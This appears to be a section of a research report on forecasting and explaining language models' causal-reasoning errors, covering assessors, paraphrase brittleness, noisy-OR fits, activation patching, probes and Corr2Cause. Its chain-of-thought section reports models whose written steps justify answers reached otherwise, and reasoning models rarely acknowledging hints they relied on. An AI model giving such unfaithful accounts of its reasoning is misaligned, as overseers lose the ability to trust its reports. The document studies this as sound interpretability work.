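An assessor is a model trained to predict whether another model will answer a particular question correctly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built assessors for 15 language models released by January 2025, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1.

The researchers first wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, or picking out the relevant information. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", and each step up is meant to cut the share of people who could answer roughly tenfold. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On samples of 50 questions per rubric, its ratings agreed well with the researchers' own. A nineteenth rating recorded how hard it was to guess the answer.

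The researchers then ran the 15 models on all the questions. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, using only questions where no other demand is higher. A model with a logical ability of 4 should therefore solve most questions at level 2 and fail most at level 5. To make the forecasts, they trained a random forest for each model, with the 19 ratings as inputs.

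The main measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that an assessor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Perfect forecasts score 1. Random guesses score 0.5, and so does using the model's average accuracy as the forecast for every question. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The assessor in the last column is a small Llama model that reads the text of the question instead of the ratings.

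| Questions to forecast | All 19 ratings | Three surface ratings | Llama reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

These are good results for such a simple method, but an AUROC of 0.75 leaves most errors hard to find. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers, and the assessor's forecasts for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If a user checked the 100 answers rated riskiest, they would find about 25 of the errors with an assessor whose AUROC is 0.84, and about 17 with one whose AUROC is 0.75.

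Forecasts for reasoning models also got worse on unfamiliar material. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think their questions were too easy to show where the strongest models fail. If so, harder questions would help, but forecasting the failures of late-2026 models would require much harder ones still.

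### Would this work for causal questions?

None of the 63 tasks in the study tested causal reasoning. The closest was a set of 130 counterfactual questions about the timing of events. It is therefore unknown whether the method works for causal questions, and there are reasons to expect it to do worse on them.

None of the rubrics covers causal structure. The table of recovery rates calls for adjustment when its rows record age, but not when they record blood pressure after treatment. The two versions have the same numbers and nearly the same words, so they would probably get nearly the same ratings, and the assessor would make nearly the same forecast for both. But a model that adjusts for every variable it sees would get only the age version right.

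Some of the assessors' success also came from features that have little to do with reasoning. The "surface" column in the table gives the results from using only how unusual a question is, how long it takes to answer and how hard it is to guess. These features would vary much less among CLadder's templated questions, so they would help less there.

Zhou and colleagues also removed questions that GPT-4o rated as highly ambiguous, highly subjective or having a wrong answer in the key, along with about 12 percent on which two automatic graders did not clearly agree. Removing them is sensible when building a test, but users can't filter out the ambiguous questions that are common in everyday causal reasoning.

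A better assessor for causal questions would include ratings for causal structure, such as whether the graph contains a mediator or a collider and whether the question concerns an intervention or a counterfactual. This would be easy to try on CLadder, where the graph and type of every question are known.

### Can people or the models themselves do better?

People are poor at predicting models' errors, according to research reviewed by Zhou and colleagues. In a 2024 challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance. In another study, people who had seen a model's earlier answers tended to overestimate how well it would do next, particularly when the model was large and the stakes were high. Human forecasts also became less reliable as models became more capable. Longer explanations made users more confident in an answer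 whether or not it was right. This is worrying for causal questions, because a model can give a fluent account of mechanisms and confounders even when its answer is wrong.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that people and models make some of the same mistakes. This doesn't help people much in predicting which causal questions a model will get wrong, because someone who would make the same mistake would have trouble predicting it.

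Models can also forecast their own failures. The usual approach is to ask how confident they are, but *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that other self-ratings usually work better. The best predictors of failure were a model's ratings of the effort a question required and of its own ability to answer it. Adding the effort rating to confidence improved the forecasts more than adding any other rating, especially for open-source models. Averaging all the ratings made the forecasts worse because some, such as those about emotions, carried little information. These ratings are easy to collect, but a model that misses a mediator may not rate the question as difficult.

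### The same question in other words

All these forecasts assume that a model either can or can't answer a given question. But a model may answer one wording correctly and fail on another, in which case testing only one wording gives a misleading result.

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (October 2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from six benchmarks and kept only the versions that other models judged to have the same meaning. Human annotators agreed with these judgements on 97 to 98 percent of the pairs they checked. About 20 models then answered every wording, typically seven to ten per question, without extended reasoning.

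The researchers call a question reliable for a model if the model answers every wording correctly, and brittle if it answers only some correctly. For the median model, 55 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were brittle, compared with 37 percent on a general knowledge test and 20 to 24 percent on two mathematics tests and a test of tool use. Only 6 percent were brittle on a set of hard factual questions, because the models got most of those wrong in every wording.

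Benchmark scores are a fairly good guide to which of two models is more reliable when the scores are far apart, but less so when they are close. In 40 of the 164 pairs of models whose accuracy differed by no more than 3 points (24 percent), the more accurate model was reliable on fewer questions. The difference was statistically significant in only 16 of those 40 pairs, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

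Averaging a model's scores over different wordings hides how consistently it answers each question. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average on the general knowledge test, but Llama 3 was 10 percentage points more likely to answer all five wordings of a question correctly, and Llama 3.1 was 9 points more likely to answer at least one correctly. A user who can recognise a correct answer and try again would therefore prefer Llama 3.1, while one who needs a correct answer however the question is worded would prefer Llama 3.

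In 11 of 12 comparisons, models' answers differed in correctness more often when the researchers reworded a question than when they repeated it. On TruthfulQA, for example, the rates for Qwen3 8B were 17.2 percent with rewording and 6.6 percent with repetition.

None of the six benchmarks tests causal reasoning, so these results may not apply to causal questions. They plausibly do for models that answer immediately, since deleting a single unimportant word could reverse GPT-5.2's answer to a CLadder question. This is less certain for reasoning models. Turning on reasoning in the Qwen3 models lowered the share of reliable general knowledge questions by about 11 points, but those questions test knowledge rather than causal reasoning, and rewording hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements about colliders.

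For the median model, 15 percent of TruthfulQA questions gave one result in their original wording and the opposite result in most other wordings. Anyone who sorts a model's causal failures into types after testing only one wording of each question could therefore make many errors of this kind.

### Do causal failures cluster by subject?

The clearest sign that errors cluster is that 33 of the 42 CausalT5K cases that most of the models got wrong are about history. Geng and colleagues conclude that models can be particularly weak on plausible stories that attribute a historical event to a single cause.

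To judge how strong this pattern is, we would need to know how many of the tested cases were about history. History is one of ten subjects, but they are not equally common in the benchmark. The 42 cases probably came from the 1,360 used to measure rung collapse, since six models took that test. If they did, and if a tenth of the 1,360 were about history, then most of the models failed on 33 of 136 history cases (24 percent) and 9 of the other 1,224 (0.7 percent). Even with that difference, predicting that most models would fail on any given history case would be wrong about three times out of four.

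Something other than the subject may make these cases hard. Chang notes that in the smaller collection that preceded CausalT5K, each subject has a "signature trap" that is especially common in it. In medicine, for example, the trap is indication bias, which arises because doctors give a treatment to the patients who most need it. If the larger benchmark inherited this pattern, an apparent weakness in history could be a weakness in one kind of reasoning. Geng and colleagues report that the most frequent traps among the 42 cases were confounding with mediators and distorted information. Disputable entries in the answer key, like the one on Weimar hyperinflation, are another possible cause of the difficulty.

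Researchers could separate these explanations by moving the same trap from one subject to another. If a story about an empire's collapse became easy when rewritten to be about a company, the subject had made it hard, probably because of what the model already knew about the history. If it stayed hard, the cause would be the trap or the answer key. Without such a test, users have some reason to be more careful with historical claims, but they can't assume the same reasoning is safe in a story about medicine.

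### Too many causal links

Some errors follow a pattern in the models' answers rather than in the questions. In *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, Patel, Patel and colleagues (November 2026) tested models on causal discovery, the task of working out the causal graph for a set of variables. They found that most of the models predicted too many causal links.

Their framework has six dimensions: model size, graph complexity, prompting strategy, variable descriptions, data quality and the treatment of uncertainty. The experiments varied only the model, the descriptions and the treatment of uncertainty, and they used a single graph, the Asia network. This standard example from 1988 has eight yes-or-no variables that connect travel and smoking to lung diseases and their symptoms.

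For each pair of variables, the researchers asked a model how likely it was that one directly caused the other, and then how likely it was that it did not. They counted contradictory or borderline answers as "uncertain". The score, known as F1, combines precision (the share of claimed links that exist) with recall (the share of existing links that the model finds). An adjustable penalty determines how much the uncertain answers count against the model. Suppose a model finds four of the network's eight links, is uncertain about the other four and makes no false claims:

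Uncertain answers ignored: precision 4/4, recall 4/4, F1 = 1.00

Uncertain answers counted as failures: precision 4/4, recall 4/8, F1 = 0.67

GPT-4o's score fell by about 0.29 under the full penalty for uncertain answers, and the score of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, fell by 0.44. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to 1.00. Patel and colleagues conclude that models often appear more capable than they are because they guess. But the penalty can never raise a score, so a fall shows only that the model gave uncertain answers. Still, if the scoring ignores those answers, a model can score higher by skipping the difficult pairs.

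The excess of links is more informative for prediction. Most models had higher recall than precision, and several of the weaker ones labeled smoking a direct cause of breathlessness even when the descriptions gave disease as the mediator. Users have more reason to doubt a link that such a model reports than one that it rejects. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the opposite bias on CausalT5K, where it rejected most of the valid claims, so the direction of the bias has to be measured for each model and task.

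Better descriptions helped the weaker models most. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.29 with only the variable names and 0.84 with the richest descriptions, while GPT-4.1 went from 0.71 to 0.82. But the richest descriptions contained hints about the graph, so some of this improvement may come from reading the answer.

GPT-5.2's nearly perfect score is also hard to interpret. The Asia network appears in many textbooks and software manuals, so the model may have memorized it. The researchers gave the models no data from which to derive the graph, so this tested prior knowledge. They plan to test models on raw data and on networks of more than 200 variables, where memory should help less.

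### When is it necessary to test the question itself?

People can predict which types of question a model will get wrong when it has a consistent weakness that they can recognise from the question. For example, GPT-4o had trouble with stories told in reverse, and GPT-5.5 scored poorly on CLadder's collider bias questions when it answered without reasoning.

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored at least 88 percent on every type of CLadder question, so the best prediction from a question's type alone is always that the model will answer correctly. Question types are still useful for deciding which answers to check first. As models make fewer errors, the remaining ones may become harder to predict from question type.

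The types also need to describe the question rather than the presumed reason for the failure. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared how language models and native speakers of eleven languages judged 179 answers to questions with numerical solutions. The raters agreed about which answers were wrong, but not about whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. Geng and colleagues measure flaws that a model detects but does not correct, which requires a similar judgement. It is easier to tell whether a question contains a mediator, and a user can check this before asking.

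Failures that depend on wording or chance cannot be predicted from the type of question, so the only way to find them is to test the question itself. If Model A's random errors are independent across attempts, asking a yes-or-no question three times and taking the majority answer cuts its error rate from 5 percent to 0.7 percent (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). If the errors depend on the wording, the user has to rephrase the question each time, because repeating it may produce the same mistake.

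Neither method would help with Model B, which would give the same wrong answer to a mediator question no matter how often someone asked it or how they worded it. Disagreement between answers is a sign that at least one is wrong, but a model can also be consistently wrong. To expose Model B's weakness, a tester needs mediator questions with known answers.

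## Can a model's causal judgements be explained?

If we could explain how a model reaches its causal judgements, we might find weaknesses like Model B's trouble with mediators without testing for each one. The explanation might come from patterns in its answers, its written reasoning or its internal activity.

### A formula that predicts the answers

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, more than 20 models and 48 undergraduates judged problems in which two independent causes can each produce the same effect. In one problem, low interest rates and small trade deficits each cause high retirement savings. A typical question is how likely low interest rates are, from 0 to 100, if savings are high and the trade deficit is small.

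There are eleven types of question. Three ask about the effect when the causes are known, two ask about one cause when only the other is known, and six ask about a cause when the effect is known to be present or absent. The researchers tried to reproduce each participant's judgements with a formula called a noisy-OR:

P(E = 1 | C1, C2) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)^C1 (1 − m2)^C2

C1 and C2 each equal 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strength m is the chance that a cause produces the effect by itself, and b is the chance that something unmentioned does. The effect is absent only if everything that could have produced it fails to do so, so the formula multiplies the chances of failure.

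Suppose b is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8. The probability of high savings is then:

Neither cause present: 0.1

One cause present: 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82

Both causes present: 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964

Suppose also that each cause is present half the time. If we learn that savings are high, the probability that interest rates are low depends on the trade deficit:

Trade deficit not small: 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.1) = 0.89

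Trade deficit small: 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) = 0.54

A small trade deficit already explains the high savings, so there is less reason to suspect low interest rates as well. The difference between the two probabilities, 0.35, measures the strength of explaining away.

For each participant, the researchers found the values of b, the strengths and the base rates of the causes that best matched the judgements. Most fits needed only three adjustable numbers, because the two causes could share a strength and a base rate. To test a fit, they left out one of the eleven types of question, fitted the formula to the other ten and predicted the missing judgement. They repeated this for every type and summarised the results as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

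*Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models* (Dettki, 2025), a thesis from the same project, reports an R² of 0.937 for people's judgements. The table gives some of the results for models. "Abstract" means random strings replaced the variable names, "distracting" means the researchers added irrelevant text, and CoT stands for chain of thought.

| Model | Original | Abstract | Distracting | Original, CoT | Distracting, CoT |
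|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.980 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.902 | 0.842 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.694 | 0.365 | 0.628 | 0.805 | 0.699 |
| GPT-4 | 0.632 | 0.929 | 0.390 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.277 | 0.585 | 0.313 | 0.973 | 0.952 |

Chain of thought made the weaker models much easier to predict and undid most of the damage from irrelevant text. It made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose judgements the formula already predicted almost perfectly. Abstract names had no consistent effect, making GPT-4 more predictable and Claude 3.5 Haiku less so. The newest models in the study date from August 2025.

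A low R² doesn't always mean that a model's answers are hard to predict, because R² also depends on how much the answers vary. The formula's typical error was smaller for GPT-3.5 (0.068) than for the reasoning model o3-mini (0.076), yet R² was 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.96 for o3-mini. GPT-3.5 gave similar ratings to most questions, so there was little variation for the formula to explain.

The scores also seem to use one average judgement for each type of question. When Dettki fitted the formula to all of Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements at once, it explained 67 percent of the variation, compared with 88 percent in the held-out test. Predictions of a model's answer to one particular question will therefore probably be less accurate than the held-out scores suggest.

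### Who is right, people or models?

People showed explaining away of only 0.10, and most models showed much more. The people weren't necessarily wrong, because the problems don't specify how strong the causes are or how often savings are high for other reasons. Someone who thinks other reasons are common might set b at 0.5. With strengths of 0.8, explaining away then falls from 0.35 to 0.12, close to what people showed.

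None of the eleven questions has a single right answer, so the study measures whether judgements are consistent with one another, not whether they are accurate. The prompts don't say whether to ignore unmentioned causes, as most models largely did. Ignoring them is sensible in a puzzle but risky in a real economy, where other causes are usually present.

People did make one clear mistake. They tended to treat the presence of one cause as evidence for the other, even when they knew nothing about the effect and the instructions said the causes were independent. No choice of causal strengths can justify this inference. Most models avoided the mistake, though irrelevant text made it more common.

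### What a good fit leaves out

The noisy-OR model predicted people's judgements with an R² of 0.937, even though it treats the causes as independent and so cannot reproduce this mistake. It also overstates how much people explain away. The values that Dettki fitted to people's judgements (b = 0.24, strengths of 0.63 and base rates of 0.53) imply explaining away of about 0.19, nearly twice what people showed. A formula can therefore fit well overall but miss the biases that a psychologist would want to explain.

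More than one explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. Dettki sees the close fit, and its stability when the names and surrounding text change, as evidence of "genuine causal computations". The stability makes it unlikely that the model was recalling facts about interest rates. But its fitted values were b = 0.002 and strengths of 0.98, so the effect almost always occurs when at least one cause is present and almost never otherwise. All eleven answers are then close to 0, a half, two-thirds or 1. A model could produce them without calculating any probabilities, by using a few rules such as "if the effect occurred and one cause is absent, the other must be present".

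These rules and the noisy-OR formula would give different answers if the problem stated that each cause works only 60 percent of the time. Varying the stated strengths would therefore be a better test of what Gemini computes than more questions of the same kind. Dettki acknowledges that the findings describe the models' behaviour and that the companies keep the internal workings private.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

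A model's chain of thought may not show how it reached its answer, because the model might settle on an answer early and write the steps to justify it. In that case, the steps would be little help in predicting its next answer.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested this by intervention. They replaced a model's reasoning with randomised steps and checked whether its accuracy changed. Separately, they kept the reasoning fixed and added a misleading hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Ideally, the model's answer should depend on the reasoning steps and not on the hint.

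They tested five ordinary models and five reasoning models, each on six sets of maths and logic problems, giving 30 combinations of model and task per group. The last two columns show the percentage of these combinations that followed each pattern.

| Steps matter | Hint matters | Interpretation | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The answer follows from the steps | 30 | 63 |
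| No | Yes | The steps justify an answer reached in another way | 20 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | A mixture of the two | 23 | 30 |
| No | No | The answer depends only on the question | 27 | 3 |

The improvement came mostly from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which owe much of their reasoning to reinforcement learning. They followed the ideal pattern in 10 of 12 cases. The other three reasoning models, which had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, followed it in half of their cases, no more often than the best ordinary model. Imitation apparently taught them to write like a reasoning model without making their answers depend any more on what they wrote.

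The four categories are crude because Fu and colleagues assigned them by statistical significance, not by the size of the effect. Randomised steps cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on long additions from 99.6 to 27.8 percent, while the hint cut it only to 97.8 percent. Both effects were significant, so the case counts as a mixture. On one set of logic problems, randomised steps lowered GPT-4's score by 7 percent, but with only 204 problems the drop was not significant, so it counts as no effect.

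Ignoring bad steps isn't always a fault. GPT-4 could add nine-digit numbers without any working, and randomising its steps hardly affected its accuracy. But when it multiplied three-digit numbers, randomised steps cut its accuracy from 82 to 4 percent. Written steps probably matter most when a model can't answer without them. On CLadder, reasoning helped GPT-5.5 far more with counterfactuals than with average treatment effects, so its steps are more likely to explain its counterfactual answers.

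Written steps that produce a model's answer can still omit something that influenced it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. This is compatible with the results for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, since a model can follow its written steps while something it doesn't mention influences which steps it writes. For example, a drink's name could affect a verdict without appearing in the reasoning.

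### Written reasoning about causal questions

Tests like these on causal questions are hard to find, and the indirect evidence is mixed. When GPT-4o rejected surprising links in stories as illogical, its explanation was believable, because the model's accuracy did depend on whether a story agreed with prior knowledge. But in its reasoning about chocolate and Nobel prizes, GPT-4o named the confounder and gave a verdict that didn't follow from that reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have mispredicted the verdict.

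The patient example would allow a direct test. Suppose a model writes that age affects both treatment and recovery, compares patients within each age group and concludes that the treatment does harm. A researcher could replace that comparison with one of overall recovery rates and let the model continue. If the model's conclusion depends on the written comparison, it should now conclude that the treatment helps. If it still finds harm, it either detected the error or never relied on that step. The first explanation is more likely if its later reasoning mentions the error.

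This would show whether the steps matter, not whether they are valid, which researchers can check separately against the formal rules of causal inference.

### How activation patching works

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation patching tests what particular activations do by copying them from one run of the model into another. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the standard procedure:

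1. Run the model on a question that it answers correctly, and save its activations.
2. Change the question so that the model no longer gives that answer.
3. Run the changed question again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the first run.
4. Check whether the original answer returns.

If replacing an activation changes the model's answer, that activation carries information the answer depends on. Repeating the test for different layers and tokens shows where the relevant information is.

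For instance, we could give a model two versions of the patient table that differ only in whether the rows record age or blood pressure after treatment. The two versions have opposite correct answers. If copying the activations for the row label from one version to the other reversed the model's verdict, the verdict would depend on what the rows represent. A model that compared the same two numbers in both versions would give the same verdict with or without the copied activations.

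In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on code. They wrote 45 sets of short programs in which a comment or a name could contradict what the code did. For example, a comment might say that a function handles odd numbers when the code handles even ones. The four small open models they tested often followed the misleading words, much as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash relied on the name of a drink rather than the data.

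Patching identified the activations through which the conflict took effect. In early layers they were at the changed word or piece of code, in middle layers at a few tokens between there and the end of the prompt, and in late layers at the end itself, where the model produces its answer. This shows where the information travels, but not why the model follows the comment rather than the code.

### What patching can't establish

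*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents patching as a way "to make definitive causal claims". This is partly justified, because patching sets an activation from outside and so counts as an intervention. But an intervention shows only that an activation affects the answer under the conditions tested. We need further assumptions to conclude that we have found the mechanism.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) identify three of these assumptions. The components a researcher has found must include every route by which the information affects the answer. The patch must not activate a route the model doesn't normally use. The measure of success must capture the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. The second assumption failed in a 2024 experiment, in which patching what seemed to be the right part of the activations changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did patching an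 unrelated part.

Lin and Liu also checked ten full papers on the internal workings of models and found that none had a section on its assumptions. Two other people checked 30 papers and also found none, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely mention such a section. Lin and Liu's ten papers are better evidence, but they are too few and too deliberately chosen to represent the field.

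Patching also doesn't answer counterfactual questions, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). Patching carries out only the second of the three steps for a counterfactual, the override. The other two steps, inferring the hidden state of the case and recomputing the outcome, need a structural causal model, which patching lacks. A researcher who finds that a patch usually changes the answer therefore can't conclude that the model gave a particular wrong answer because of that activation. That would be the same kind of mistake as predicting Ben's test score from the average student's.

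### Does an effect survive other changes?

Researchers often explain a model's internal workings by measuring the effects of several components separately and combining the results. This assumes that each component's effect stays the same when the others change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that patching one component at a time generally can't test this assumption.

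Suppose we measure how strongly a model prefers the right answer while we replace the outputs of two attention heads, A and B:

| | B unchanged | B replaced |
|---|---|---|
| A unchanged | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| A replaced | 2.0 | ? |

Replacing B adds 0.5 when A is unchanged. If B's effect carries over, the missing number is 2.5. If the missing number is 2.0, replacing B does nothing once A has changed. Ordinary patching doesn't supply the missing number. Nor does it usually supply the 2.0 in the lower left, because replacing an earlier head normally changes the output of a later one too. Researchers have to hold B at its original output for that measurement and replace both heads for the other. They can then calculate how far B's effect fails to carry over:

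both replaced − only A replaced − only B replaced + neither replaced

Kadu and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on unfinished sentences about two people. In one, John gives somebody a drink and the model has to supply that person's name. One group of attention heads copies the missing name, Mary, and an earlier group steers those heads away from John. In a typical case, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by only 2.6 percent, although the largest deviation within a case was typically 17 percent. The average deviations were also small in a second experiment with 24 new sentences.

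This is reassuring for one well-studied mechanism. But the experiment fixed the later head's output, so it didn't test whether the earlier head changes that output. There is also little reason to expect the same result for a causal question, because whether to adjust for a variable depends on its place in the graph. A component that detects a table of subgroups should therefore have a different effect when the rows record age than when they record blood pressure, and an explanation that only added up separate effects would miss this.

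### Patching the written reasoning

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) uses patching to test whether an answer depends on a model's chain of thought. The researchers run a model with and without written reasoning. They then copy activations from the run without reasoning into the other run, at the positions of the reasoning tokens, and measure how much less likely the answer becomes:

drop = log P(answer, unpatched) − log P(answer, patched), or 0 if this is negative

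If the answer's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.3, its log probability would drop by log 3, or about 1.1. That alone wouldn't show that the reasoning mattered, because replacing any large set of activations might disrupt the model. The researchers therefore also patch the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. If this caused a similar drop, the reasoning tokens would be no more important than the rest of the text.

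Unlike randomising the steps, this method leaves the written reasoning unchanged, so there is no planted error for the model to correct. It would suit cases where a model identifies a confounder and then leaves it out of its answer. A small drop at the tokens that name the confounder would suggest that the model mentioned it without using it.

### How easily does an answer flip?

Internal activity might also help to identify wrong answers, even if it doesn't explain them. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much they had to change a model's activations before its answer changed. They hypothesise that a wrong answer usually has weaker internal support, so a smaller change is enough to alter it.

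They first used a tool called the Jacobian lens to estimate which word each of the last ten layers was leading towards just before the answer, and picked the most common one. They then pushed the activations in all ten layers towards or away from that word:

new h = h + α × (length of h / length of v) × v

Here h is an activation, v is the direction associated with the word, and α is the strength of the push. With α = 0.05, the push is 5 percent as long as the activation. The researchers raised α in steps of 0.01, up to 0.50, until the meaning of the answer changed. The smallest α that changes the meaning is the answer's causal robustness margin.

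They tested three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on five sets of factual questions. Right answers had larger margins on average for every model on every set. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B's average margin was 0.086 for right answers and 0.033 for wrong ones. But the ranges overlap a good deal. A randomly chosen right answer has a larger margin than a randomly chosen wrong one 56 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 50 percent by chance.

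Token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next words, is simpler than the margin and requires no intervention. On three of the five sets, it separated right from wrong answers better than the margin did for all three models. Combining the two often improved the predictions slightly, but on medical exam questions, adding the margin made them slightly worse.

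The results for common misconceptions are the most relevant to causal reasoning. Both right and wrong answers about misconceptions had large margins, meaning they were hard to change. For two of the three models, changing a wrong answer about a misconception took a bigger push on average than changing a right answer to a trivia question.

The margin should therefore be better at detecting inconsistent errors than consistent ones. A small push might change the answer of a model that guessed between two causal graphs, but probably not the answer of a model that always adjusted for blood pressure, because that mistake comes from a stable habit. This is a prediction, since the study did not test causal reasoning, but it could be tested on CLadder by comparing the margins for different types of question.

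### Do models know more than they answer?

Two 2026 studies examined models' internal activity on causal tasks using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that, on CLadder questions, a probe can find the effect direction that fits the evidence given, even when the model's yes-or-no answer doesn't express it.

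The other study, *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), gave Qwen2.5-7B records of controlled interventions. The researchers trained a probe on 504 questions about which variable an action affected, or how long the effect took to appear, and tested it on 360 questions from different families of problems. The probe recovered a good deal of information about the mechanisms. But even when prompted to reason causally, the model itself found about a third of the causal links, and only about one in nine of the links it proposed was correct.

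These findings resemble GPT-4o's behaviour on stories told in reverse. It could put the events in the right causal order but still answered questions about them wrongly. In each case, the model seems to have had useful information that it didn't use in its answer. If this is common, some causal failures might be fixable without teaching the model anything new.

But a probe shows only that information about the right answer is present in the activations, not that the model has worked out the answer or could use it. CLadder makes this problem worse because surface features of its questions predict most of the answers. A model's activations are bound to reflect those features, so a probe could do well by combining them even if the model does not.

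Pairs of questions with the same numbers but different graphs would expose such a probe, just as they would expose a model that ignored the graph. If the probe succeeded on both questions in each pair, researchers could then patch the information it found and see whether the model's judgement changed.

Outside researchers can run such tests only on models whose weights are available. For closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, they have only the answers and whatever reasoning the companies show.

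## Do longer reasoning and step-by-step procedures make the answers more reliable?

Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.5's CLadder score from 81 to 95 percent. Researchers can study what the extra reasoning contributes with Corr2Cause, the set of correlation problems that Jin and her co-authors wrote to make recall useless. A known procedure can solve these problems, so researchers can check a model's work at each step.

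Jin, Liu and colleagues built the benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) from all the distinct causal graphs with two to six variables. Each question lists which lettered variables are correlated or independent, and the model must decide whether a claim such as "A directly causes C" follows. The variables form a closed system, so there are no hidden common causes.

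About 85 percent of the right answers are "no", so a program that always answered "no" would be 85 percent accurate without ever recognising a valid claim. The researchers therefore used F1, with precision as the share of accepted claims that are valid and recall as the share of valid claims that the model accepts. GPT-4's published percentages imply that in April 2023 it accepted 779 claims, of which 163 were valid, and missed another 179 valid ones:

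Precision: 163 / 779 = 0.209

Recall: 163 / 342 = 0.477

F1: 2 × 0.209 × 0.477 / (0.209 + 0.477) = 0.29, or 29 on a scale of 0 to 100

GPT-4's F1 score was only slightly higher than the 26 that always answering "yes" would get. Always answering "no" would score 0. The best of the seventeen models, an older one trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 33.

### The PC algorithm on three variables

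The PC algorithm takes its name from Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works out which arrows a set of correlations settles and which it leaves open:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Erase the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or once certain others are known. Keep a note of those others.
3. Find every case where two variables with no line between them both have a line to a third. If the third is not in the note for that pair, it is a collider, so point both arrows at it.
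4. Add any other arrow that can point only one way, because the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new collider.

Suppose A and B each correlate with C. A and B are independent of each other but become dependent once C is known, like rain and the sprinkler once we know the pavement is wet. Step 2 erases the line between A and B because they are independent. They are independent without knowing C, so C is a collider and the graph is A → C ← B. No other graph fits, so "A causes C" is valid.

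Now suppose that A and B correlate but are independent once C is known. Step 2 erases the same line, but this time C is in the note, so it can't be a collider. Three graphs remain:

A → C → B

A ← C ← B

A ← C → B

"A causes C" is true only in the first, so the right answer is "no". The claim may be true, but it does not follow from the correlations.

Even the first verdict depends on the system being closed, with no hidden causes. Otherwise, one hidden cause could affect A and C and another could affect B and C, producing the same correlations without any arrow from A to C. A model with a perfect score on Corr2Cause would still have to account for hidden causes in real data, where they can rarely be ruled out.

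A problem with three variables is easy to work out mentally. Six variables have 15 pairs to check, and the benchmark's six-variable graphs fall into 2,207 groups, each made up of graphs that can't be distinguished using correlations. The work is long but mechanical, so writing out the steps should help.

### What the fine-tuned models had learned

Jin and colleagues also trained models on about 206,000 of these questions. The scores on the original test were excellent. The researchers then changed the test questions in two ways that left the right answers unchanged. They reworded the claims, or they reversed the alphabet so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. These are some of the F1 scores:

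| Fine-tuned model | Original | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.98 | 56.41 | 53.92 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 65.01 | 46.96 |

The PC algorithm gives the same answer whichever letters name the variables, so these models were not carrying out anything like it. On the renamed questions, RoBERTa's errors were mostly failures to identify valid claims. For indirect causes, its recall fell from 94 to 30 percent while its precision stayed at 91 percent. It had apparently learned what valid claims looked like in the training questions and often failed to recognise them when the letters changed.

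All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, but the results are still a good reason to distrust a high score from a model trained on questions from the same generator as the test.

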